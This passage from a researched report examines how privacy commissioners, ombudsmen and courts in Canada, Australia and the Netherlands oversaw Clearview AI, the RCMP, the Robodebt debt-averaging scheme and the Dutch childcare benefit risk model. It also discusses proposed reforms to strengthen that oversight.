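Clearview said that its software could not exclude British Columbia. Justice Iyer, writing for a unanimous appeal court, reasoned that if so, access to the province was essential to the business, which made the company's connection to it substantial. Clearview warned that, on that reasoning, a single photograph of one resident would bring a company anywhere in the world under provincial law. Iyer replied that this case concerned the systematic collection of billions of images, and that Clearview's position would make any company like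 it immune from domestic privacy law.

In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. The court's public case file, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), showed no decision by early June.

Justice Feasby also upheld Alberta's order, but he found that parts of the province's privacy rules violated freedom of expression, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Court of King's Bench of Alberta Strikes Provisions of PIPA for Unconstitutionality* (2025) explains. He struck out the words that limited "publicly available" publications to things like magazines, books and newspapers. The order still stood because Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, according to a summary in Canadian Lawyer. Companies with better reasons for copying public web pages may now have more freedom in Alberta than before Clearview sued.

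| Jurisdiction | Power over Clearview | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | Recommendation, with the option of going to the Federal Court | Clearview rejected two of the three recommendations |
| British Columbia | Binding order | Two courts upheld it; Clearview sought a further appeal in April 2026 |
| Alberta | Binding order | A court upheld it in May 2025 but struck out part of a regulation; the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) page lists an appeal for 9 October 2026 |
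| Quebec | Binding order | No ruling on the merits by April 2026, according to Davidson and Ariganello (2026), in *Scraping The Surface* |

The orders have had less practical effect than the court victories suggest. The British Columbia appeal court recorded that Clearview had continued collecting facial images of people in the province after July 2020. Four years after the order, Clearview had clearly complied only with the ban on selling its service there, and it had stopped those sales before the order was made.

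The orders' effects were mostly legal. Clearview cannot lawfully return to British Columbia on its old terms, and appeal judges have confirmed that provincial privacy law applies to a foreign company that collects images of residents' faces over the internet. Clearview could have ignored a recommendation without legal consequences, but it had to go to court to escape an order, so the courts had to decide who was right.

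### The police force that disagreed and complied

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, was one of Clearview's Canadian users and publicly acknowledged this in February 2020. Daniel Therrien, then the federal privacy commissioner, investigated the force under the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions and is separate from the law that applied to Clearview. In June 2021 he reported his findings directly to Parliament in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the Way Forward* (2021). He concluded that the RCMP had broken the Act by running hundreds of searches on an illegally compiled database.

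Therrien's argument depended on section 4 of the Act, which limits the personal information a federal institution may collect. An officer who searches Clearview's database receives photographs and links, so the RCMP collects information each time. According to IT World Canada, his principle was that an institution may not collect personal information from a third party that had gathered it unlawfully.

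The RCMP disagreed. According to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2021), the force thought it unreasonable to have to assess whether its vendors complied with Canadian law, and held that section 4 did not require it to. The text gave the RCMP some support, since the commissioner had to read this duty into the section. But under the RCMP's interpretation, the police could buy information that a company had no right to gather, which would make a law limiting what the state collects easy to get around.

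The RCMP nevertheless accepted the commissioner's recommendations, according to *Privacy Act Reform for the Age of AI* (Cofone, 2026), a law professor's submission to a government review of the Act. By its own account, the force had already stopped using Clearview in July 2020, "when the company ended its operations in Canada" (*Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner*, 2021). The recommendations therefore cannot explain why the searches stopped, but the joint investigation, which was under way when Clearview left, probably contributed.

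The disagreement returned in 2024, when the commissioner's office reported on Project Wide Awake, an RCMP programme for collecting information from open sources. The office again found that the force had to check whether its suppliers had acted lawfully, and the RCMP again accepted the advice but disputed that the law required it. Cofone calls this the "characteristic failure mode" of an ombudsman-style office facing a powerful institution. That seems a little harsh, since an agency that changes its practice has done most of what the commissioner wanted. However, an agency that doesn't think the law requires the change can reverse it when it wants a product badly enough.

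No court has ruled on the RCMP's reading of section 4 of the Privacy Act, which has been in dispute since 2021. The federal privacy commissioner cannot issue an order for the RCMP to challenge, and the Act lets people go to the Federal Court only when an institution refuses them access to their records. In British Columbia, where the commissioner can issue orders, Clearview challenged the one against it and got a court ruling within about three years.

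In the meantime, Therrien and the other Canadian privacy regulators drafted guidance for police forces on facial recognition. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2021), Therrien also asked for legislation clarifying that information does not count as public where people reasonably expect privacy. Such legislation would have ruled out the argument that Clearview later won in part in Alberta.

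### Quebec's duty to declare a biometric database

The commissioners learned about Clearview from the press, when the company already had Canadian customers. Quebec has a rule meant to give its privacy commissioner, the Commission d'accès à l'information, earlier notice. Under the province's Act to establish a legal framework for information technology, anyone who creates a database of biometric characteristics, such as measurements of faces or fingerprints, must declare it to the commission, whether they are a public body or a company. The declaration is now due at least 60 days before the database goes into service.

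Quebec requires agencies to notify the commission of such a database, and the commission has binding power to set conditions for it, forbid its use or order its destruction. The GDPR's prior consultation duty is weaker in one respect, because an agency has to consult only if it decides for itself that a serious risk remains. Quebec's duty depends on the kind of data, which leaves an agency less room to avoid it.

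The duty still relies on organizations to report themselves. A foreign company that believes Canadian law does not apply to it is unlikely to declare anything. A police force that only searches a vendor's database may also fall outside the rule, since it has not created one. The RCMP used Clearview in roughly this way, so even a federal copy of Quebec's rule might not have covered it.

### The corrective action plan

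In 2026 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the federal government, reviewed the Privacy Act and published 23 proposals for changing it. Several directly affect AI. The law would require departments to assess how their programmes affect privacy, which only a policy requires now. Departments would also have to show that they need the data they collect. People could ask how an automated system contributed to a decision about them and have a human review the decision. Personal data that a system infers would count as data the department had collected.

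Cofone points out that the government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers about 97 institutions, while the Privacy Act covers more than 250. The directive also gives individuals no rights. He supports most of the government's proposals but finds gaps in their wording. The duty to assess privacy, for instance, would apply when a programme uses personal data "to make a decision about someone". A camera system that scans every face in an airport makes no such decision until it flags a match, so it might escape assessment. He would apply the duty to any AI system that processes personal data on a large scale, and would require departments to check that their data suppliers had obeyed the law.

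The government proposes requiring an institution to write and publish a "corrective action plan" when the commissioner finds that it has broken the Act. If the institution failed to comply, the matter could go to the Federal Court. This would give the commissioner's findings more weight, and Cofone wants Parliament to adopt the proposal.

He also thinks it is too weak. A finding would have to go through at least two more stages before it had any binding consequence, and an AI system can make thousands of decisions an hour while officials draft a plan. For urgent or systemic violations, he wants the commissioner to be able to order an institution directly to modify, suspend or discontinue a system. He also wants financial penalties, because a bad reputation does less harm to a department than to a company.

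Cofone writes that the commissioners of Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta have issued binding orders for decades without a successful constitutional challenge, and that the federal Information Commissioner, who enforces the access-to-information law, can issue them too. This seems to answer the objection that an officer of Parliament should not act as a judge.

His claim about how orders work is less secure. He argues that institutions behave better during an investigation when they know an order could follow, so a commissioner rarely needs to issue one. He cites a 2008 article on the provincial commissioners as evidence. The Clearview case only partly supports him. The company left Canada during the investigation, but it refused the other two recommendations after the commissioners had told it that orders would follow. Departments are probably easier to persuade than a foreign company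 with its whole business at stake, though nobody has tested this on the RCMP.

The RCMP case shows another weakness in the corrective action plan. The Federal Court would become involved only if an institution failed to comply. The RCMP accepted the recommendations, so it could have written a satisfactory plan, carried it out and continued to dispute the law without going before a judge. Cofone proposes writing the duty to check suppliers into the statute, which would settle the dispute whatever powers the commissioner had.

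### A new regulator for companies

The federal government has proposed stronger powers to enforce privacy law against companies, but it would give them to a new regulator instead of the Privacy Commissioner. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34 on online safety and Bill C-36 on privacy in the private sector. The Canadian Press' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026) explains that a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would administer both. The commission could issue binding orders and impose fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue for the worst offences. The Privacy Commissioner would oversee only the Privacy Act, which covers government.

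If both sets of reforms passed unchanged, a company that misused AI would face orders and fines, while a ministry that did the same would face a corrective action plan. The stronger powers would also go to the less independent office, since Cabinet would appoint the new commission's five members, whereas the Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament. On its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36*, OpenMedia objects that the commission would report to the minister for AI, whose job includes attracting AI investors.

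There is a reasonable case for the new body. Officials want Canadians to have one office to turn to when they deal with companies. Taylor Owen of McGill University told the Canadian Press that regulating the world's most powerful companies may require a powerful regulator. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa agreed that strong regulators are needed, but thought it was a big mistake to move work away from an office that was doing it well.

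The change would indirectly affect oversight of government AI. Therrien could find the RCMP at fault because his office had already found, under the private-sector law, that Clearview had collected its images illegally. Under the new arrangement, the commission would judge the company. In a similar case, the Privacy Commissioner would depend on the commission, which has its own priorities, to establish that the company had collected the images illegally before finding the police at fault.

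Officials expect the commission to take about 18 months to set up. Bill C-36 is not likely to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The House of Commons began its second-reading debate on Bill C-34 in October 2026. In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, Geist (2026) counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and a commission that does not yet exist. Ontario's commissioners made much the same complaint about Bill 194.

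### The joint resolution on AI in health care

Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy regulators still act together, as they did on Clearview. On 15 September 2026 they adopted a resolution, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health and Health Research* (2026), which they published on 29 October. They want governments to require by law that AI in health care meet the same six principles that Ontario's privacy and human rights commissions recommend. They also ask governments to consult the privacy regulator when drafting the rules, and to require everyone who develops, buys or uses such systems to have a working accountability framework.

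The Ontario legislature's committee had refused to make that last request a legal duty two years earlier. Every privacy regulator in the country supports the resolution, which covers AI scribes, the subject of Ontario's audit, but governments may decline all of it. Some of the regulators can issue orders in their own provinces. In the accompanying news release, *Canada's federal, provincial, and territorial privacy commissioners and ombuds* (2026), the regulators promised to coordinate joint enforcement "to the extent possible".

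The regulators also advise developers to find out where their training data came from and make sure it was lawfully sourced. The federal commissioner's office has been giving the RCMP much the same advice about its suppliers since 2021.

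## Australia: the Ombudsman and the Robodebt scheme

Canada's privacy commissioner told Parliament plainly that the federal police had broken the law, but he could not get a court to settle it. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman failed in a different way in 2017, when he examined the Robodebt scheme, which billed welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. He criticised its letters, helpline and planning, but did not clearly say whether it was lawful. The scheme ran for another two and a half years, and his report helped its supporters defend it.

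The public came to call the scheme Robodebt. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand, and the scheme used no machine learning.

### How the averaging worked

Centrelink, the welfare agency that the Department of Human Services ran, calculates benefits fortnightly, and recipients report their earnings for each fortnight. The tax office's figures show the total an employer paid someone over a year or a whole job. Human Services had compared the two sets of records since 2004.

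*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), by then acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn, describes how this worked before Robodebt. The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer asked the recipient for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Staff could spread an annual figure evenly over the period only as a last resort.

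Robodebt removed most of the officer's work. From July 2015 staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases, and from July 2016 the department's software applied it automatically. Human Services expected to make about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17. The department no longer asked employers for information. Instead, the recipient got a letter about the discrepancy and had to go online to confirm or correct the figures. If the recipient did not respond, or left gaps, the software spread the tax figure evenly over the period of employment on the tax record and treated the result as the person's actual income. It then sent a bill for the overpayment calculated from that income.

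Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight until the end of June, truthfully reporting that she has earned nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. Her employer's tax record mistakenly covers the whole year, so the software divides her $20,800 by 26 fortnights.

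| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit paid | Benefit the software allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $1,600 | $800 | None claimed | Not relevant |
| 13 fortnights out of work | $0 | $800 | $550 | $200 |

The software bills her $350 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, or $4,550. Until early 2017 it could also add a 10% recovery fee automatically, which brings the total to $5,005. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from six years earlier.

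Something similar happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms H. She left her job in November 2010, moved, and claimed unemployment benefit. The tax data showed her working for the same business all year, so the software averaged her pay across the year and Centrelink billed her for $5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment while she was still disputing the bill. Centrelink's own files showed that it had phoned or written to the employer in December 2010 and confirmed that she had left. In January 2017 a manual check cut the debt to zero.

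Mr S, a casual security guard, said that he claimed benefits only when he had no shifts. The website asked him to confirm the tax office's figure for his annual income, and he did, because the total was right. That led to a bill for $3,777.43, which Centrelink also later reduced to zero.

Averaging could overstate a debt, but it sometimes favoured the recipient. Several of the people whose complaints Glenn described did owe something, though usually a fraction of the first bill. When his office asked Human Services how many debts were likely to be too high, the department said it had never modelled this.

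### Warnings inside the government

The Department of Social Services, which is responsible for welfare law and policy, had doubts before the scheme began. In December 2014 its lawyers advised that the legislation did not support using annual income to work out fortnightly benefits, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme. In February 2015, Human Services briefed the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law might have to change.

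Later papers omitted the warning. On 27 February, Human Services officials assured Social Services that the new approach would not change how they assessed income or calculated debts. In March, a cabinet committee approved the scheme based on a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor any legal obstacle. The Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services, since he knew that averaging would be central to the scheme. It cleared Morrison because he had relied on what the departments gave him, as ministers usually do.

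This matters for judging the Ombudsman because a written answer to the central legal question existed two years before he began his investigation. He had to find that answer and understand what it referred to.

### What the Ombudsman asked for and what he received

The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about debts raised under Robodebt between November 2016 and January 2017. On 11 January 2017 it notified both departments that it was investigating on its own initiative.

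The Ombudsman's staff raised the legal question quite early. At a briefing on 6 January, Human Services told them that averaging was nothing new, and the staff asked which provision of the law allowed it. The later exchange with Social Services went as follows.

| Date in 2017 | Request from the Ombudsman's office | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Any legal advice on averaging, past or present | On 23 February, one piece of advice, from January 2017 |
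| 24 February | The earlier advice that the law would have to change, with any related documents | On 1 March, the 2014 and 2017 advice, with a misleading explanation |

Social Services requested the January 2017 advice after the Ombudsman's investigation began. It asked one of its lawyers whether officials could lawfully average income as a "last resort" when they had no other information. The lawyer answered yes in a few lines, adding that the advice was general and did not take into account where the information came from. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that the advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

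The phrase "last resort" had been a fair description of the old process, in which an officer approached the employer first. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services no longer approached employers, so having "no other information" often meant only that the recipient had missed a letter or lost some payslips. The department had reason to expect this to be common, because in its 2015 pilot only 40% of people contacted it after receiving the first letter.

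When the 19 February request arrived, two Social Services lawyers told colleagues that it also covered the 2014 advice. Officials planned to send both documents but then sent only the newer one, with the approval of Serena Wilson, a senior official in the department.

The Ombudsman's office discovered the omission by accident. Human Services had already given the office the February 2015 briefing to Morrison, which mentioned the advice that the law would have to change. The Ombudsman's staff noticed the reference and asked for the advice itself.

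Social Services then sent the 2014 advice, with covering text claiming that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in 2015 to meet the legal concerns and that the advice concerned a different version of the scheme. The Royal Commission found both claims false. Social Services did not send the instructions that officials had given the lawyer in 2014, which would have shown that the second claim was false.

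The Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. Human Services had assured her in 2015 that it would not use averaging, but in January 2017 she learned that it was doing so. She could have told the Ombudsman this, but instead she supported the claim that the scheme was lawful. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared four of the six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, including a colleague of Wilson's who had worked on the same replies.

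Meanwhile, Human Services was trying to influence the report. On 30 January the Ombudsman's office sent the department an outline and asked for comments, which is a normal way to catch errors. One official told colleagues that this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". Another wanted to remove the "problem areas", particularly the passages on accuracy and fairness. It is hard to tell how much of the final wording came from the department, but the office sent the outline before it had seen the 2014 advice.

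The Ombudsman's powers were stronger than the exchange suggests. One of the Social Services lawyers pointed out to colleagues that Glenn's request was informal, and that they would have very few grounds for withholding anything if he issued a formal notice. The officials' deception was serious, but Glenn could have compelled access, and by 1 March he had a document in which government lawyers contradicted the scheme's legal basis.

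### The 2017 report

Glenn published his report in April 2017, and much of it is good. He thought it unreasonable and unfair to make people collect evidence from several years ago when the Department of Human Services had legal powers to get it and they did not. He told the department to reconsider who should bear the risk of a debt calculated on incomplete information, and suggested that it test a large sample of debts. His eight recommendations included explaining averaging clearly in the letters, helping people obtain records from employers and banks, and evaluating the scheme before expanding it.

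He was also "satisfied the debts raised by the OCI are accurate", given the information the department had at the time. (OCI, short for online compliance intervention, was the software's official name.) This was true in a narrow sense, since the woman in the example above would have owed $4,550 if she had earned $800 in every fortnight. But the dispute was about whether an average is evidence of what anyone earned in a particular fortnight, and his conclusion depended on assuming that it is.

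Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, had already answered the legal question a month before Glenn's report appeared. On 8 March, he ruled in an individual case that averaging could not establish a debt. He found that it could at most raise enough doubt to justify further enquiries, and that Centrelink had to prove the debt. A lawyer working for Human Services advised that the case involved no important legal principle and that the department should accept the decision without appealing. The department did so and continued to average other recipients' incomes. An appeal would have risked a ruling that applied to all of them.

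The Royal Commission harshly criticised Glenn for leaving out a passage on legality that his office had drafted. It thought he should have included the passage even though he had not taken any of the steps open to him to resolve the question. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, quotes the Commission's conclusions that the investigation "did more harm than good" and gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". People who wanted the scheme to continue could use the report to defend it against advocacy groups, the media and political opponents.

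A reader could easily take the report as a finding that the scheme was legal. Nine years later, the Anti-Corruption Commission wrote that the Ombudsman had determined that the system was operating consistently with the legislation. A minister under attack in 2017 could hardly be expected to read the report more cautiously than investigators who had all the documents. Human Services had paused the scheme in January 2017 while it fixed some of the problems, and the scheme resumed after the report came out.

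It seems unfair to blame Glenn for all of this, because officials had misled him and he had only about three months. Even without being certain about the law, he could have written that government lawyers had disagreed about the scheme's legal basis and that a court or tribunal should decide.

Human Services agreed to all eight recommendations. Two years later, in April 2019, a new Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, reviewed its work on them and was pleased that it had made "significant progress" (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2019). An ombudsman's success is usually measured by the share of recommendations that a department accepts and carries out, and by that measure the Robodebt investigation had gone well.

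### The court case and the refunds

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. On 27 November the Federal Court made orders in a recipient's case, *Amato*, with the government's consent (barnoldlaw, 2021, a legal blog that reposted a later Ombudsman's report). The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and later cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had collected.

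By then, the first legal advice against averaging was almost five years old. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. It settled with victims for $1.2 billion in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Justice Murphy, who dealt with the class action, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known it was unlawful.

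Money could not repair all the damage. A woman Glenn calls Ms C wrote to the minister in January 2017 that she had lost her job because of the stress of dealing with Centrelink and was having suicidal thoughts. Two weeks later, her debt fell from $4,386.09 to $507.55.

The government elected in 2022 set up the Royal Commission, which heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. The information the departments had kept from the Ombudsman became public only because the Commission, which could summon officials and demand their emails, went through the correspondence.

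### The duty to assist

Five of the recommendations listed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the Ombudsman.

1. Departmental heads should have a legal duty to make sure that their departments use their best endeavours to assist an investigation, and their staff should have a matching duty.
2. The Ombudsman should have a power to obtain information equivalent to one that the Auditor-General already has.
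3. Each department's own lawyers should oversee its replies to investigations that the Ombudsman starts on his own initiative.
4. The Ombudsman should keep a log of communications with the department.
5. His powers to refer questions to the old appeals tribunal, or to recommend that a department refer them, should carry over to its replacement.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Commission's numbered recommendations, some only in principle. Parliament put the first two into law in the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, which took effect on 15 February 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*.

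Under the Act, agency heads and their staff must assist the Ombudsman in carrying out his functions, and he has wider access to their records (Australian Parliament, *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, 2024). This includes remote access, according to InnovationAus' *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*. Anyone who withholds reasonable facilities and assistance could be committing an offence, according to Wong's *Stronger watchdog powers to prevent robodebt repeat*.

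With these powers in 2017, Glenn's staff could probably have searched the Social Services files themselves. They might have found the 2014 advice before officials decided whether to hand it over, along with the instructions that showed the covering explanation to be false. A duty to assist would also have made it harder for officials to interpret a request as narrowly as possible.

The threat of punishment is less new, since knowingly giving false or misleading information to a federal body was already a crime in 2017, punishable by up to 12 months in prison. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence. Key admissions came out in its own hearings, and a criminal court cannot use them. The new duty may deter officials from misleading the Ombudsman, but the lack of a trial in this case may weaken that deterrent.

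Both changes in the Act concern information. The Ombudsman still cannot order a department to switch off a program or cancel a debt. The duty to help with his work is also not a duty to tell him, before he asks, about a new automated system or legal advice against one. The Anti-Corruption Commission considered the Royal Commission's measures sufficient to prevent this kind of misconduct from recurring, and the prime minister's department told it in February 2026 that all five recommendations on the Ombudsman were in place. The measures may be enough to stop officials from lying to him, but they do not address the case where an Ombudsman has the crucial document and does not pursue the legal question.

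### Automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments

A first test came almost immediately, with the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under the framework, people on unemployment benefits face penalties, up to the loss of their whole payment, if they repeatedly fail to do things such as apply for jobs or attend interviews. AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled* explains that Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that a human decision-maker had to consider a person's circumstances before reducing or cancelling the payment, but the computer system kept operating as before.

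Between April 2022 and July 2024 it automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people. It cancelled those of another 45 after officials had introduced a pause, according to a statement by the charity Brotherhood of St. Laurence, *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025). These numbers are far smaller than Robodebt's, but these people lost their income, whereas most Robodebt victims received a bill.

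Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, opened an investigation on 4 February 2025, eleven days before the new Act took effect, and later widened it, as he announced in *Targeted Compliance Framework Investigation*. He published his first report in August. This time the law was clear. In the news release for his office's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, he said that the cancellations were not lawful and that their effect on job seekers was likely to be "profound, if not catastrophic".

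He also found that, after more than three years, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had not set up the Digital Protections Framework that the 2022 law required as a safeguard. The department therefore broke that law in two ways, through its software and by failing to write the rules meant to control the software.

In March 2024 the department received draft legal advice about the risk that it was acting unlawfully, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Anderson thought it should have acted at once. Instead it "chose to continue the status quo", and the cancellations went on until July. Much the same had happened with Robodebt in 2014, when government lawyers noticed the problem first and their advice changed nothing for the people affected.

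Advocacy groups had also been warning about the framework from the start. Anderson began his investigation seven months after the main run of cancellations ended, so it could not have stopped them. It is also unclear how much the new powers helped him, since he had started before they existed. His investigation clearly improved on the one in 2017 because he was willing to decide whether the system was lawful.

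The department (DEWR) accepted all the recommendations on the day the report came out, as its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) shows. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), appeared in December. It covered how the government was making amends for the cancellations and how it supervised the employment service providers whose decisions can lead to penalties. The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it.

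Carrying them out is taking longer. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* lists fixing known faults behind some cancellations and removing automated decisions "where required by law" as work for 2026. Parliament had required human decisions four years earlier.

### The promised law on automated decisions

Both scandals came from ministries that automated decisions under laws written for human officials, or under a new law that their software did not follow. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in all government services. It also recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear way to seek a review. Departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, how the process works, and release their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

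That last measure might have been the most useful one for Robodebt. Anyone who read a rule telling the software to divide annual income evenly across fortnights would have seen the problem it caused for casual workers, without having to ask the department the right question first.

The Commission also wanted the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its fairness, bias and ease of use. Such a body could examine a system before anyone complained, whereas the Ombudsman's office opened its Robodebt investigation after months of complaints.

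The government agreed in 2023 to create the legal framework. In February 2025, the Senate passed the Ombudsman's new powers but rejected a Greens amendment urging the government to go further in its response to Robodebt. That August, Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that included changes to the oversight of automated decisions in social security. His *Robodebt must never happen again* (2025) describes the legal fix as overdue and criticises the government for again leaving it to independents and minor parties.

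## The Netherlands: warnings about childcare benefit fraud detection

Unlike the agency behind Robodebt, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to pick which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. The office made parents repay a whole year's benefit over small gaps in their paperwork. It falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

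The National Ombudsman, the data protection authority and the human rights institute all investigated. The Ombudsman could only make recommendations, while the data protection authority could inspect offices, demand files and impose fines. Yet the Ombudsman published his findings three years before the data protection authority did.

### How the software chose whom to check

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefits. The benefits office, a branch of the tax office, pays within eight weeks based on what parents enter in their applications, and checks the information later. This is quick but easy to abuse. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Afterwards, the benefits office focused even more on fraud, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*,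 a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

The office began using its risk model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications, producing a scorecard with a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare. Each month the software scored every new or amended application between 0 and 1, and caseworkers checked the 100 with the highest scores by hand. They could not see why the software had picked an application, but they could hold back the payment and ask the parents for evidence.

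One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because a foreigner must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to receive it, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A Polish nurse registered with a Dutch town and an Indian engineer with a residence permit would both qualify, yet both would get a higher risk score than a Dutch applicant with the same details. The data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory because an indicator for lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

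The scorecards show that the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever other passport they held. Many accounts of the scandal get this slightly wrong, including the European Parliament question *The Dutch childcare benefit scandal, institutional racism and algorithms*, which describes dual nationality as one of the algorithm's indicators.

Second nationalities did appear in the work of a separate anti-fraud team, which pursued childcare organisations it suspected of organising fraud. When the team received a tip, it ran a database search on the parents involved, using a standard form that included nationality. It ran 213 such searches between May 2018 and February 2019. In early 2014 it had also requested data on every recent applicant with Ghanaian nationality, and then did the same for Bulgarians. The team recorded in its notes on the Ghanaian search that it had found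 no link between nationality and abuse.

### The all-or-nothing rule

A check was dangerous because the benefits office reclaimed the full benefit if it found a gap in the parents' records. Parents had to prove how many hours of childcare they had used, what it cost and that they had paid every invoice in full. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €8,000, and the parents can prove that they paid €9,700 but have lost a receipt for €300. Under the office's all-or-nothing approach, they would owe €8,000, rather than the €240 they would owe if the office cut the benefit in proportion.

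The Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) says that the law had no hardship clause, but that the benefits office and the courts were also harsher than the law required.

The best-known case shows how the rule could trap people who had paid all their bills. The National Ombudsman's report *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017) describes how the benefits office decided in July 2014 to end the benefit of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. Inspectors had found gaps in the records of the agency and its childminders, but had checked only 20 to 30 files.

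From September the families got no money, and many could no longer afford the childcare. Because they had not paid for a full year of it, the office decided they had also lost their right to the benefit for January to August. In the autumn it demanded repayment of that benefit, and often of the benefit for 2012 or 2013 as well.

If the office labelled parents' conduct as intent or gross negligence, it refused them a repayment plan based on what they could afford. The question in the European Parliament mentions debts of tens of thousands of euros, lost homes and jobs, and more than 1,000 children taken into care.

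The anti-fraud team picked these 232 families after tips about their agency, not because of the risk model. In the wider scandal, the model made some parents much more likely to be checked. If a check had led only to a routine letter, a bad indicator would still have been discriminatory, but it would not have ruined anyone.

### The National Ombudsman in 2017

As with Robodebt, officials knew of the problem early. According to the parliamentary committee, civil servants at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment pointed out in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. Letters to the minister about it followed that winter.

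The Ombudsman's investigation began with a lawyer's complaint in February 2016. She said the benefits office was taking far too long to handle her clients' objections and had cut off every family at the agency. The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published his team's report in August 2017, almost three years after the payments stopped.

Van Zutphen's team found that the office had ended the benefit before asking parents for evidence. The law required it to ask for evidence first, then remind the parents, then suspend payment if there was a concrete suspicion, and end the benefit only once it had established that something was wrong. The office explained that parents might otherwise have had time to "create" documents. Van Zutphen answered that people can forge documents at any stage, so this was no reason to skip the steps.

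The parents filed 390 objections. The office missed the legal deadline for 41% of them, by 18 months on average. Meanwhile, its computer system rejected new applications with a start date of 1 September, the day after the old benefit ended, and the office did not tell parents that a later start date might be accepted.

Van Zutphen recommended that the office follow the legal procedure, apologise to the parents and compensate them. The office was free to decline, and it largely rejected the recommendations that cost money. A month after the report, the Ministerie van Financiën's internal memo *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017) examined the legal consequences of apologising. The parliamentary committee later found that the government had treated the case as an isolated one whose problems were already solved, and had offered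 the parents only limited damages.

Anyone who read the whole report had good reason to think the case was not isolated. In his foreword, van Zutphen said it bore a worrying resemblance to another heavy-handed check by the same office. That check had left 3,745 families waiting three to six months for a different child benefit in 2015.

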